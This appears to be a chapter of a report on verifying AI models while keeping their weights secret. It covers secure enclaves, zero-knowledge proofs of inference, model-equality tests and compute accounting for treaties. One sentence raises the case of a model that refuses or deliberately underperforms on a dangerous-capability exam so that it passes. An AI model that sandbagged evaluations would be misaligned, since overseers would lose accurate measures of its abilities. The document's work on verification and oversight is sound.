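An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so the machine's owner and the cloud company's staff see only scrambled data. The following procedure combines the steps from OpenMined's first pilot, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which uses PySyft.

1. The evaluator writes the test program with the help of mock versions of the model and the questions, which have the right format but invented contents. Both sides read the program and agree on what it will release.
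2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave with the agreed software. According to *Double Blind Evals*, hosting the enclave gives that side only one extra power, which is to switch it off.
3. The enclave creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key that never leaves it.
4. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint and the public key with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is the attestation.
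5. Both sides check the manufacturer's signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they approved. If somebody has changed one line, the fingerprints won't match.
6. The developer encrypts the weights, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and both upload them. Only the enclave can decrypt either.
7. The enclave fingerprints the model and the test, then runs the program in a closed-off area where neither side's code can interfere with the rest.
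8. It releases the agreed result, such as a percentage, with a signed statement linking the result to both fingerprints. Then it shuts down and erases what it held.

Reviewing the program in the first step is essential because the enclave will run a bad program exactly as written. If the program printed the first thousand weights as a score, the enclave would release them. The developer's code could likewise copy the questions into the output. Each side therefore wants to read all of the other's code, but that code may contain secrets. *Double Blind Evals* lets the parties redact some of it, which protects those secrets but leaves the reviewer less certain of what will run.

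Schnabl and colleagues' scheme is also designed to link the inspected version to the one in use, which Huawei's British centre struggled to do. The enclave publishes the signed result in a public log. The developer then serves customers from another enclave, which starts only if the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it. An enclave can also round the weights and certify that the smaller file came from the original, but the certificate doesn't show that the two behave identically. The scheme doesn't cover models that the developer runs outside enclaves.

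### What the seal costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of AI chips. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, and rounded each weight to half a byte to make the model fit. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three tests: a general-knowledge quiz, a summarising task and a set of chat messages, some of them toxic.

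| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4 CPU cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 8 CPU cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| AI chip, no enclave, less rounding | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10 per cent slower than a CPU outside an enclave. It cost about twice as much because the team had to rent a larger machine and leave some of it outside the enclave. Doing without an AI chip added the most expense, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the chip. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the chip with a CPU outside an enclave.) A test that needed a million tokens would cost $58 instead of $1.20, which is affordable, but take more than six days instead of an hour and a half.

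AI chips with built-in enclaves should remove most of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times with such chips. But Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), who worked with NVIDIA's H100 chip in *Mind the Trust Gap*, called the delay negligible for large enough models, such as Qwen-32B, which has 32 billion weights.

OpenMined tried an H100 enclave with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. The pilot used GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion weights, and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins. Trask and colleagues report that the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The machines ran for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reading and approving the computation. The participants also found the technical checks hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

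In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and inexpensive. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, ran unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own. OpenMined says neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. This test gives much better evidence than the 2024 pilot did that companies will agree to such tests. But Flash-Lite was neither Google's newest model nor its most capable, so the company had less to lose than it would with a leading model.

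Leading models need many chips working together. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's enclaves were limited to one chip at a time, while a two-terabyte model needs at least eleven. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal proprietary details.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have outlined two ways to protect both the model and users' data. One uses AI chips with their own enclaves, and the other links a CPU enclave to a chip without one. *SpliTEE* (2026) proposes dividing the work between an enclave and an ordinary AI chip. It assumes the chip's owner may look at the data but will run the calculation correctly, which is risky if the owner is a developer with a reason to cheat.

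Large models can run in a protected system, but outsiders may not yet be able to confirm that the protection works. In slides from 2026, Google describes a service that runs a model with 4 billion weights on CPU enclaves, and says speed and memory make models above 20 billion a significant challenge. But its Private AI Compute service runs the latest Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. An outside auditor has checked the design of that service, and Google says it still plans to add further attestation so that others can verify the service independently.

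### Who has to trust the chip

Attestation replaces trust in the other party with trust in the chip's manufacturer. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, both sides have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, which makes the result harder to forge but the weights easier to steal. Suppose three makers' enclaves each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken. Forging matching results requires breaking all three, which has a chance of about 1 in 8,000, but stealing the weights requires breaking only one, and the chance that at least one is broken is 14 per cent.

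In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied the model and ran the cloud platform that was supposed to hide the questions from Google. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* says the platform is designed to release secrets only to authorised programs. Google hired the security company NCC Group to test it, as *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* describes. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, a separate examination of Google's cloud, found that isolation and attestation basically worked as intended on machines with Intel processors and H100 chips, but also found weaknesses to fix. These checks are useful, but an evaluator who doubts Google's word might still prefer another company's cloud.

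Outside researchers find the chips hard to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) investigates details that NVIDIA's documents mention only briefly. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, whereas the analogue circuit for comparing warheads has about 500 components, which an inspector can X-ray.

Published physical attacks have weakened trust in these enclaves, and Intel and AMD have replied that they don't claim their designs can withstand such attacks. Schnabl and colleagues, however, rely on encrypted memory to stop even someone with physical access. If the attacks work, a developer who keeps the machine could more easily extract the evaluator's questions, and an evaluator who keeps it could more easily extract the weights. Trask and colleagues say neither side has to trust the cloud company, but that is true only if the company's technicians can't break the chip's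 protections either. The jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could be built on neutral ground, where each side could watch the other.

Ansari argues that governance hardware needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, a standard he compares with IAEA verification. This works well for test results, because the parties can throw out a suspect result and repeat the test. It is less reassuring for the weights, because an inspector who finds a broken seal on a uranium cylinder can measure the contents again, but a broken seal on a server may mean that someone has a permanent copy of the weights.

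### Why the question has to come first

Both sides have to trust the enclave and agree on what it will test before anyone uses it, as with the information barrier used for warheads. The enclave is far more flexible than the barrier because it can run almost any program. An agreed program could read the weights, measure internal activity or retrain the model, then release a single score. If the seal held, the evaluator would get the benefit of white-box access without being able to copy the weights, contrary to the developer's fourth premise.

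A surprising score is difficult to investigate because each new question needs a new program and another approval. An evaluator who learns that a model got 51 per cent may want to know which questions it missed, and then why. If an investigation took 200 steps and each needed 27 minutes of discussion, the discussions alone would fill more than eleven eight-hour days. They would probably take longer if the secrets were real, since lawyers and security staff would also want to read the code.

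Some findings depend on noticing something nobody thought to measure, such as the imaginary Anthropic employees that revealed one model's bias in *AuditBench*. Those would have been hard to include in a list of measurements approved beforehand. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions limits on questions as a drawback of existing arrangements and expresses hope that privacy software will make outside scrutiny routine. Enclaves could make standard tests routine, but they don't remove the limits on questions.

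The parties could loosen this restriction by letting the enclave send full answers to the evaluator alone. The evaluator could then keep asking private questions, as it could through an ordinary interface. But if the enclave also released the model's internal activity in full, the evaluator could use it to reconstruct the weights the enclave is meant to protect. Cyber tests like AISI's are also hard to run in an enclave, because an agent that needs the internet must have a connection to the outside. The evaluators could simulate a network inside the enclave instead, but the tests would be less realistic.

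Secrecy also makes disputed results harder to settle. If a model scores poorly on a hidden safety test, its developer can't check whether some questions were badly written or had wrong answers in the key. A third party trusted by both sides could review the questions, but that would add another organisation that could leak them.

The parties might instead put an AI auditor in the enclave. They would approve the auditor and the form of its report, and the auditor would choose its own questions as it went along. This would allow a more open-ended investigation without showing the evaluator every intermediate result, but the evaluator would have to rely on an auditor whose work it couldn't see. In their work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could at least check their AI agents' mistakes against the transcripts.

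## Proving facts about weights that stay hidden

After testing a model, an evaluator still has to establish that customers get the same one. Huawei's British centre could never show this in general for telephone software. Cryptography can tie a test result to a specific weight file. Newer methods also let a developer prove a fact about the file, such as its score on a test, without showing the file to anyone.

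### Fingerprints and what they leave out

A commitment reduces a file to one number, called a fingerprint. A toy version for a model with four weights, 12, 7, 25 and 3, starts with a total of zero. For each weight in turn, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the weight, divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder as the new total. The final total, 748, is the fingerprint. Changing the second weight from 7 to 8 changes the fingerprint to 700.

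The toy example has only 1,009 possible fingerprints, so a cheat could easily find other weights that also give 748. Real fingerprints typically have 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that have the same fingerprint. A developer that publishes a fingerprint therefore can't switch files later and claim that nothing changed. The developer can also mix a secret random number into the calculation, so that a thief can't use the published fingerprint to confirm that a stolen file is genuine.

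This exactness causes problems when a model changes often, because every update and every version with rounded weights has a new fingerprint. A developer that updated its model weekly would replace it about four times during an evaluation of 20 working days. The fingerprints don't show whether an update fixed a spelling habit or removed the model's refusals.

The product can also change while the weights stay the same. A developer could fingerprint the product's standing instructions, filters and tools too, but some of these may change daily, and a small edit to the instructions can change the product's behavior more than a week of training.

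### Comparing two interfaces

Someone who can't check a fingerprint can compare behaviour instead. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the public interface, and collects many answers from each. One way to compare two answers is to count the positions where they have the same token. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, measures the difference between the piles, and repeats this many times. If the difference between the original two sets is larger than nearly all the shuffled differences, the public interface probably serves a different model.

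*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the test on dishonest providers. When a provider secretly replaced a smaller model with a more coarsely rounded version, the test caught it less than 20 per cent of the time. The rate was usually only about 5 per cent, which a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would match by chance. The test worked better on larger models, but a provider can make detection harder by using the substitute for only some requests.

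The test can also wrongly flag honest providers, because different software for running the same model can produce noticeably different answers, even at a reputable company. So a statistical comparison is an easy way to catch a crude substitution, but it is much too weak to support a treaty or a safety certificate.

### Turning a model into equations

Physicists adapted the zero-knowledge proof to compare warheads, but cryptographers designed it for calculations, and running a model is a calculation. The developer (the prover) wants to convince an evaluator (the verifier) that weights with a given fingerprint produced a given result.

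First, software rewrites the calculation as equations. Suppose one step of a model multiplies the inputs 2 and 5 by two secret weights, 3 and 4, and adds the results to get 26. The equations are *a* = 2*w*₁, *b* = 5*w*₂ and *a* + *b* = 26. The prover has to show that it knows values for *a*, *b* and the weights that satisfy all three equations, and that these weights match the fingerprint. For steps that are hard to write as sums and products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

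A verifier can't check billions of equations one by one, so the prover combines them into polynomials and the verifier tests these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the verifier picks a point at random from about 2 billion, a false polynomial has roughly a 1 in 700 million chance of passing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common method that reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of this kind, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

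In the simplest proofs, the verifier sends random challenges live. A recording of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because the two sides might have agreed on the challenges beforehand, as Kassaras and Maglaras (2020) point out in *ZKPs*. To solve this, the prover usually calculates each challenge by hashing the proof so far, which produces a file that a regulator can check years later.

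The equations have to describe the calculation exactly, but AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. A tiny difference can change one token, and then every token after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On ordinary text, this version's first choice of next token matched the original's in 86.3 per cent of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

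That accuracy may be good enough for customers, but the proof covers only the whole-number version. If the developer serves the ordinary version, the evaluator again has to determine whether two similar models behave alike.

### Proving one test score

Suppose a developer wants to prove that the model with a particular fingerprint scored at least 90 on a test of 100 multiple-choice questions.

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint before it sees the questions. Otherwise it could train a model on them first.
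2. The evaluator sends the questions, the answer key and an exact marking rule.
3. The developer runs the model and keeps every intermediate value.
4. Software turns the run into equations and adds a few for the marking. Each answer counts as 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and the total minus 90 has to be in a table of the numbers from 0 to 10.
5. The developer fingerprints the intermediate values and answers the random challenges about them, with masking so that its replies don't reveal the values.
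6. The evaluator checks the replies against both fingerprints.

If the proof is valid, the evaluator knows that the score was between 90 and 100. He doesn't learn the exact score, which questions the model missed, or any of the weights. He also doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, as he would with a secure enclave. But the developer sees the questions, since its own machines have to run the model on them. The evaluator therefore needs new questions for the next test.

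### What the proofs cost

In 2024 a system called zkLLM showed that such proofs were possible for language models of a useful size. zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every new token. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, which cuts much of that time.

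*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an answer from GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Two systems from 2026, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, handle far larger models. Solberg describes FlashProve in some detail as a rival.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
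| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for about 32 tokens | 0.68 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute | 0.69–0.94 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second | 0.009 |

The figures come from different machines and security settings, so they are only a rough guide. Checking a proof takes much less time than producing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 2.4 seconds to check a proof for a model with 7 billion weights. DeepProve takes up to 3.7 seconds, and Sable takes 19 seconds for the proof in the table.

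With Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. One reason is the number of intermediate values Sable has to handle, about 600 billion for a 16,384-token text. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, while the model's weights fill about 64 gigabytes. Rounding the weights more coarsely doesn't help much, since *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that text length affected proving time far more than weight precision did.

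These proofs are fast and cheap enough for a single test. If every question took 4,096 tokens, including the model's reasoning, Sable could prove 100 answers on one chip in about two and a half hours for $6.40. FlashProve would need about 15 minutes if the questions were short and the answers were one letter. Both systems prove individual answers, so someone would still have to build the step that marks them, but this should add little work.

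Sable isn't zero-knowledge, however. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token. It can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's first choice.

Long tasks are now a more serious obstacle than model size. Maverick has 401 billion weights, though it uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token, and the largest models may not be many times bigger. But an AI agent that breaks into a test network might produce a million tokens. Proving them would take nearly seven hours at Sable's speed for its longest text, and in practice much longer, because part of the work grows with the square of the length. The proof would also have to cover the network and the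 agent's tools.

Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but a developer could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in a thousand at 50 times the normal cost would raise its computing bill by 5 per cent. If the developer secretly used another model for 1 per cent of answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, as long as it had to record each answer before learning which ones it would have to prove. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, likewise conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand.

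In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove more about each answer, including the hidden instructions and the reasoning budget, without changing how the developer serves its model. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time, and Song has not yet shown that the fastest version hides everything it should.

Developers with less to hide can use methods that need less computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* lets a customer check an answer in 12 milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the American AI safety non-profit MIRI, proposes running the calculation again and comparing the results, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they become viable".

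### Outputs, training rules and safety

A developer can prove that a model gave a stated answer or reached a stated score, because both are the result of a fixed calculation. In principle, the developer can also prove that it followed a training rule. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for proving light retraining, needs two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 90-day training run on the same machines would take about 246 years.

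*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving that the finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses. It estimates that this would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training took. But the estimate adds up separate measurements of individual operations on made-up data. The method also shows only how well the finished model performs, so it can't show, for instance, that the developer left certain data out of the training.

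Proving that a model is safe is different from proving that it gave a particular answer. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) examines one narrow part of safety: whether a model gives away a secret. If one prompt makes the model reveal the secret, a developer could prove that like any other answer. Proofs for a few thousand randomly chosen prompts would support a claim about how often the model reveals it. Certifying that no permitted prompt has more than a small chance of revealing it would require accounting for every permitted prompt, which testing one at a time can't do. For safety in general, people haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, so nobody can write the equations a proof would need.

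A valid proof also doesn't make a weak test more informative. A developer might prove that its model scored below 20 on a virology exam when the model had refused to answer or had performed below its ability. The evaluator could ask for a second proof, on a version the developer had retrained to answer. This would be more informative, but someone would also have to check the retraining.

### When the marking needs an expert

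A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but it may take a virologist to decide whether a model's plan for growing a virus would work, and nobody can write her judgement as equations. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied checks of this kind, which have to consult a source outside the calculation, such as an expert, a laboratory test or the web. They call this source an oracle.

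They proved that no zero-knowledge method works for every such check. Their proof uses a standard assumption called the random oracle model, in which an oracle gives random but fixed answers. The result holds even if the verifier may work much longer than the original calculation, and even if the method only has to stop cheats with limited computing power. It also holds for a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but must not be able to recover all of it or find another secret that passes the same check.

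Suppose a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests. A dishonest company could pick a molecule that fails, invent passing results for it, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest one. A buyer would see the same thing in both cases, so he can't tell the two companies apart unless he orders a test of the molecule, and to do that he has to know what it is.

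The result also applies to debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If only the honest side knows the secret, the judge and the opponent can recover the secret by pooling what they see.

Chiesa and colleagues show that some checks can't be private, but others might be. An evaluator of a language model, such as the virologist, is usually better off than the buyer of the molecule because they need to see the model's answer, not its weights. One answer reveals very little about a trillion weights, though the answer itself may be dangerous.

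The problem can be avoided if the oracle signs each answer digitally. Every check of this kind can then have a zero-knowledge proof that is quick to verify. The only other assumption is that there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The virologist could read 100 plans in private and sign her mark for each one. The developer would then prove that the committed model wrote the plans and that at least 90 of the signed marks were passes, without showing the evaluator any of the plans. The evaluator would have to trust the virologist to mark honestly and to guard her signing key.

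An audit doesn't need a signer if it can be written entirely as an ordinary program. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of ZkAudit, a 2024 system that verifies calculations on private models and private training data.

### What a true score gives away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the claim it proves, but the claim itself can reveal information. An evaluator learns very little from a proof that a model scored at least 90 out of 100. But if he may keep asking with different thresholds, he needs only seven yes-or-no answers to find any score from 0 to 100. If he then asks for the score on the same test without question 37, he can tell whether the model got that question right. With enough of these queries, he could build a list of the model's answers and use it for distillation.

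*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about exchanges where one side has a secret. Even when every answer is accurate, the transcript as a whole can gradually disclose it. Shorter exchanges or less precise answers might help, but could also make the result less reliable.

The proofs can also use up a privacy allowance. Solberg reports that FlashProve's hidden fingerprint can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts at 24 texts a batch. A service that proved 10 million short answers a day would reach the limit in less than two days. If it proved only a random thousandth of them, it could continue for four and a half years.

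An evaluator and a developer would therefore need to agree on a limit for the total leakage across all tests, and on who tracks it. The research Daley cites, which covers six narrow tasks, offers a way to measure this leakage, but not yet for a whole inspection system.

### Choosing the claim

Lawfare set out the optimistic case in April 2026. One country runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the correct code ran on the correct data. For a fixed test on a declared weight file, this restores something like the nuclear separation, because the evaluator gets a credible answer without ever holding the file.

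A proof can show that the data match a fingerprint, but not that the fingerprint belongs to the developer's most dangerous model. Someone has to establish that by other means, just as someone has to confirm that the first warhead in a template comparison is genuine.

The two sides also have to choose the test. The go/no-go line of 20 per cent enrichment was useful because physicists already knew how enrichment relates to bombs. A test score of 90 has no such fixed meaning. A developer would prefer a test that its model passes comfortably. An evaluator would want new questions, a retrained version of the model and the right to investigate odd results, all of which would cost more and reveal more.

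Daley adds that no zero-knowledge protocol can settle how much risk governments should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence. But better proofs let the two sides debate these questions without anyone handing over the weights.

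## Counting chips and computation instead of examining weights

Tests and proofs cover only the models that a developer declares. To catch undeclared models, researchers have proposed monitoring the equipment that produces them, as IAEA inspectors do at enrichment plants. Nobody can count the copies of a weight file, but inspectors could count the chips that produce new models and check what those chips are used for.

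Nobody can copy a chip over a network, and very few companies can make one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

### What a large training run needs

For a dense language model, which uses all its weights for every token, a standard estimate is

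operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Predicting the next token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of the top speed of an NVIDIA H100, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Finishing the run in that time therefore takes about 26,000 chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the chips would draw about 26 megawatts, which is much harder to hide than a drive containing the finished weights.

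The owner could also do this run on about 7,100 chips over a year. The run takes about 2.6 million chip-days, so inspectors have to count chip-days as well as chips.

### A ledger for chip time

If someone diverts uranium, it is missing at the next stocktaking. Chips that have spent three months training a secret model are still in their racks. An inventory of chips can't reveal this, so compute accounting also tracks how the owner used them:

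unexplained computation = computation the chips did − computation the declared work needed

Here are 100 days at an invented data centre with 100,000 chips.

| Entry | Chip-days (millions) |
|---|---|
| Work done, estimated from power readings | 8.0 |
| Declared training run | 2.6 |
| Declared service to customers | 4.9 |
| Unexplained | 0.5 |

If the estimate of work done has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, or 0.4 million chip-days, the gap is within the normal range of error. But an owner who hid this much computation in each of five successive periods would have almost enough to train another trillion-weight model.

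At an enrichment plant, the expected error is 0.2 per cent. With an error that small, the data centre's gap would be 31 standard deviations and impossible to miss. The 5 per cent figure is invented, however, and nobody knows how accurate a real system would be. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training.

The nuclear goal of detecting a 75 kg loss within a year is also tied to what a bomb needs, while 9 × 10²⁵ operations is only the size of an example. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international control, four of which would forbid training above a set limit. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand.

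### Checking the entries

Inspectors could start the inventory by registering each chip at the factory, and later check the locations of a random sample. Software could help locate a chip by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

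Next, the owner declares what its large clusters did and provides fingerprints of the code, the data and the checkpoints saved during training. Power meters can suggest whether the chips did more work than declared. Network monitors can test whether the traffic between chips fits the declaration, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results.

Inspectors could also re-run samples of the declared work. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints of the trillion-weight model. The inspectors pick 30 of the stretches between checkpoints at random. For each stretch, a computer trains the first checkpoint on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This takes 3 per cent of the original computation, or about 78 days on 1,000 chips. If one stretch in ten was falsely declared, the sample would include at least one of them about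 96 per cent of the time. If only one stretch in the whole run was falsely declared, the chance of including it would be 3 per cent.

Because chips round differently, inspectors have to allow for results that don't match exactly, and a cheat could exploit that allowance. A developer might also construct checkpoints that pass the comparison without having done the training.

The re-running has to happen somewhere both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trusted cluster" for this. The inspecting side supplies, guards and runs the computers. The inspected side controls the room around them, supervises the operators, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information goes out. It may also need to line the room with metal to block radio signals.

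Compute accounting doesn't entirely avoid examining weights. Inspectors can count chips and measure power without them, but the trusted cluster needs the weights to repeat the training. The weights stay secret only if the cluster is secure, and a cluster that receives several developers' models would attract thieves.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to establish four things: that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known chips did no other large job, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. The paper covers only activity that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. It proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle establish all four things.

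| Layer | What the inspector sees | What stays confidential | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work, or only a verdict on them | Weights, data and code | Features that a state can't defeat; ways to recognise disguised work |
| Network taps | Whether sampled traffic fits the declarations | The traffic itself, which trusted computers analyse | The taps, the analysis and the trusted clusters |
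| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the work adds up and re-run samples match | Weights and data, inside the trusted cluster | Detection of faked training; predictions of normal power use; tamper-proof casings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff reports on agreed subjects | Other company secrets, if staff keep to those subjects | Little new technology, but protection from retaliation |
| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Matters outside those questions | A reliable way to recognise coordinated lies |
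| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can find | Nothing by agreement | Nothing that needs the other side's cooperation |

The chip's own security features would give the most complete record, but the record would come from the same chip that is being monitored. Such features also have a mixed history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the features had a flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

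Separate taps and sensors avoid some of this, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. But a tap that catches all the traffic would require changes to the networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. The traffic also has to be unencrypted, or the owner has to share the key. The owner will also want assurance that the taps aren't being used to spy for anyone else. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the designs, take apart a random sample of the devices, and limit what the devices can send.

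Power meters are simpler, but an owner could hide extra work by claiming that its declared program was inefficient. To catch this, inspectors need a good estimate of how fast an efficient version would run. Sensors would also miss small violations. Baker and colleagues think taps and sensors would be most useful where a small share of undeclared computation isn't a major concern.

The layers that rely on people are closest to being ready. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet about a violation. A state could still choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. It may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a way to strengthen interviews, but don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

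If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. A disciplined team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and a flaw in a trusted cluster could undermine both taps and sensors. A cheat can also choose which of the four parts of the job to attack, so monitoring known data centres thoroughly achieves little if another is easy to hide.

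### Finding a hidden data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities are the hardest part of the problem. They measure a facility's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. One with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

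In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. This is only one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the owners of these data centres weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors can't rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

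At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips could train the trillion-weight model in 26 days, and 10,000 could do it in about 260. So the whole run could take place inside a facility that inspectors might never find.

Sales records help identify who owns AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a million chips could still finish the example run in under three days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

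The problem should get easier over time if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, because hidden stocks could then grow only through smuggling or a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is currently infeasible. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

### What inspectors could use today

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, export controls and physical inspections. But many of the methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are still at the research stage. These include counters built into chips to record how much work the chips do, and proofs that a training run happened as declared.

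H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and power. But NVIDIA built them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari thinks someone determined to cheat could defeat them fairly easily. A program that distinguishes AI training from other work was 95 per cent accurate when cloud customers weren't trying to fool it, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who were.

Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. He suggests that chip production might stay concentrated enough to enforce their adoption until sometime between 2032 and 2036. The ratings come from his own reading of published work, not from tests or a formal survey of experts, so they are a better guide to which methods need work than to exact dates.

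Political obstacles may matter more for simpler methods. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and discussed three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents and chip shipments in one searchable place | High feasibility |
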